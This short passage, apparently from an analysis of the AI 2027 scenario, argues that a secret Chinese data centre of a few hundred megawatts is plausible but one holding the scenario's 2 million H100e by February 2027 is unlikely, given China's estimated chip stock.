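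With so many sites missing, nobody outside China can be confident which Chinese data centre is the largest, and a secret site of a few hundred megawatts could easily exist. A secret site as large as AI 2027's zone is much less likely. The zone's 2 million H100e in February 2027 would be more than half of the chips China probably had at the end of 2026, and Alibaba, Huawei and many other companies are already using a large share of those elsewhere.
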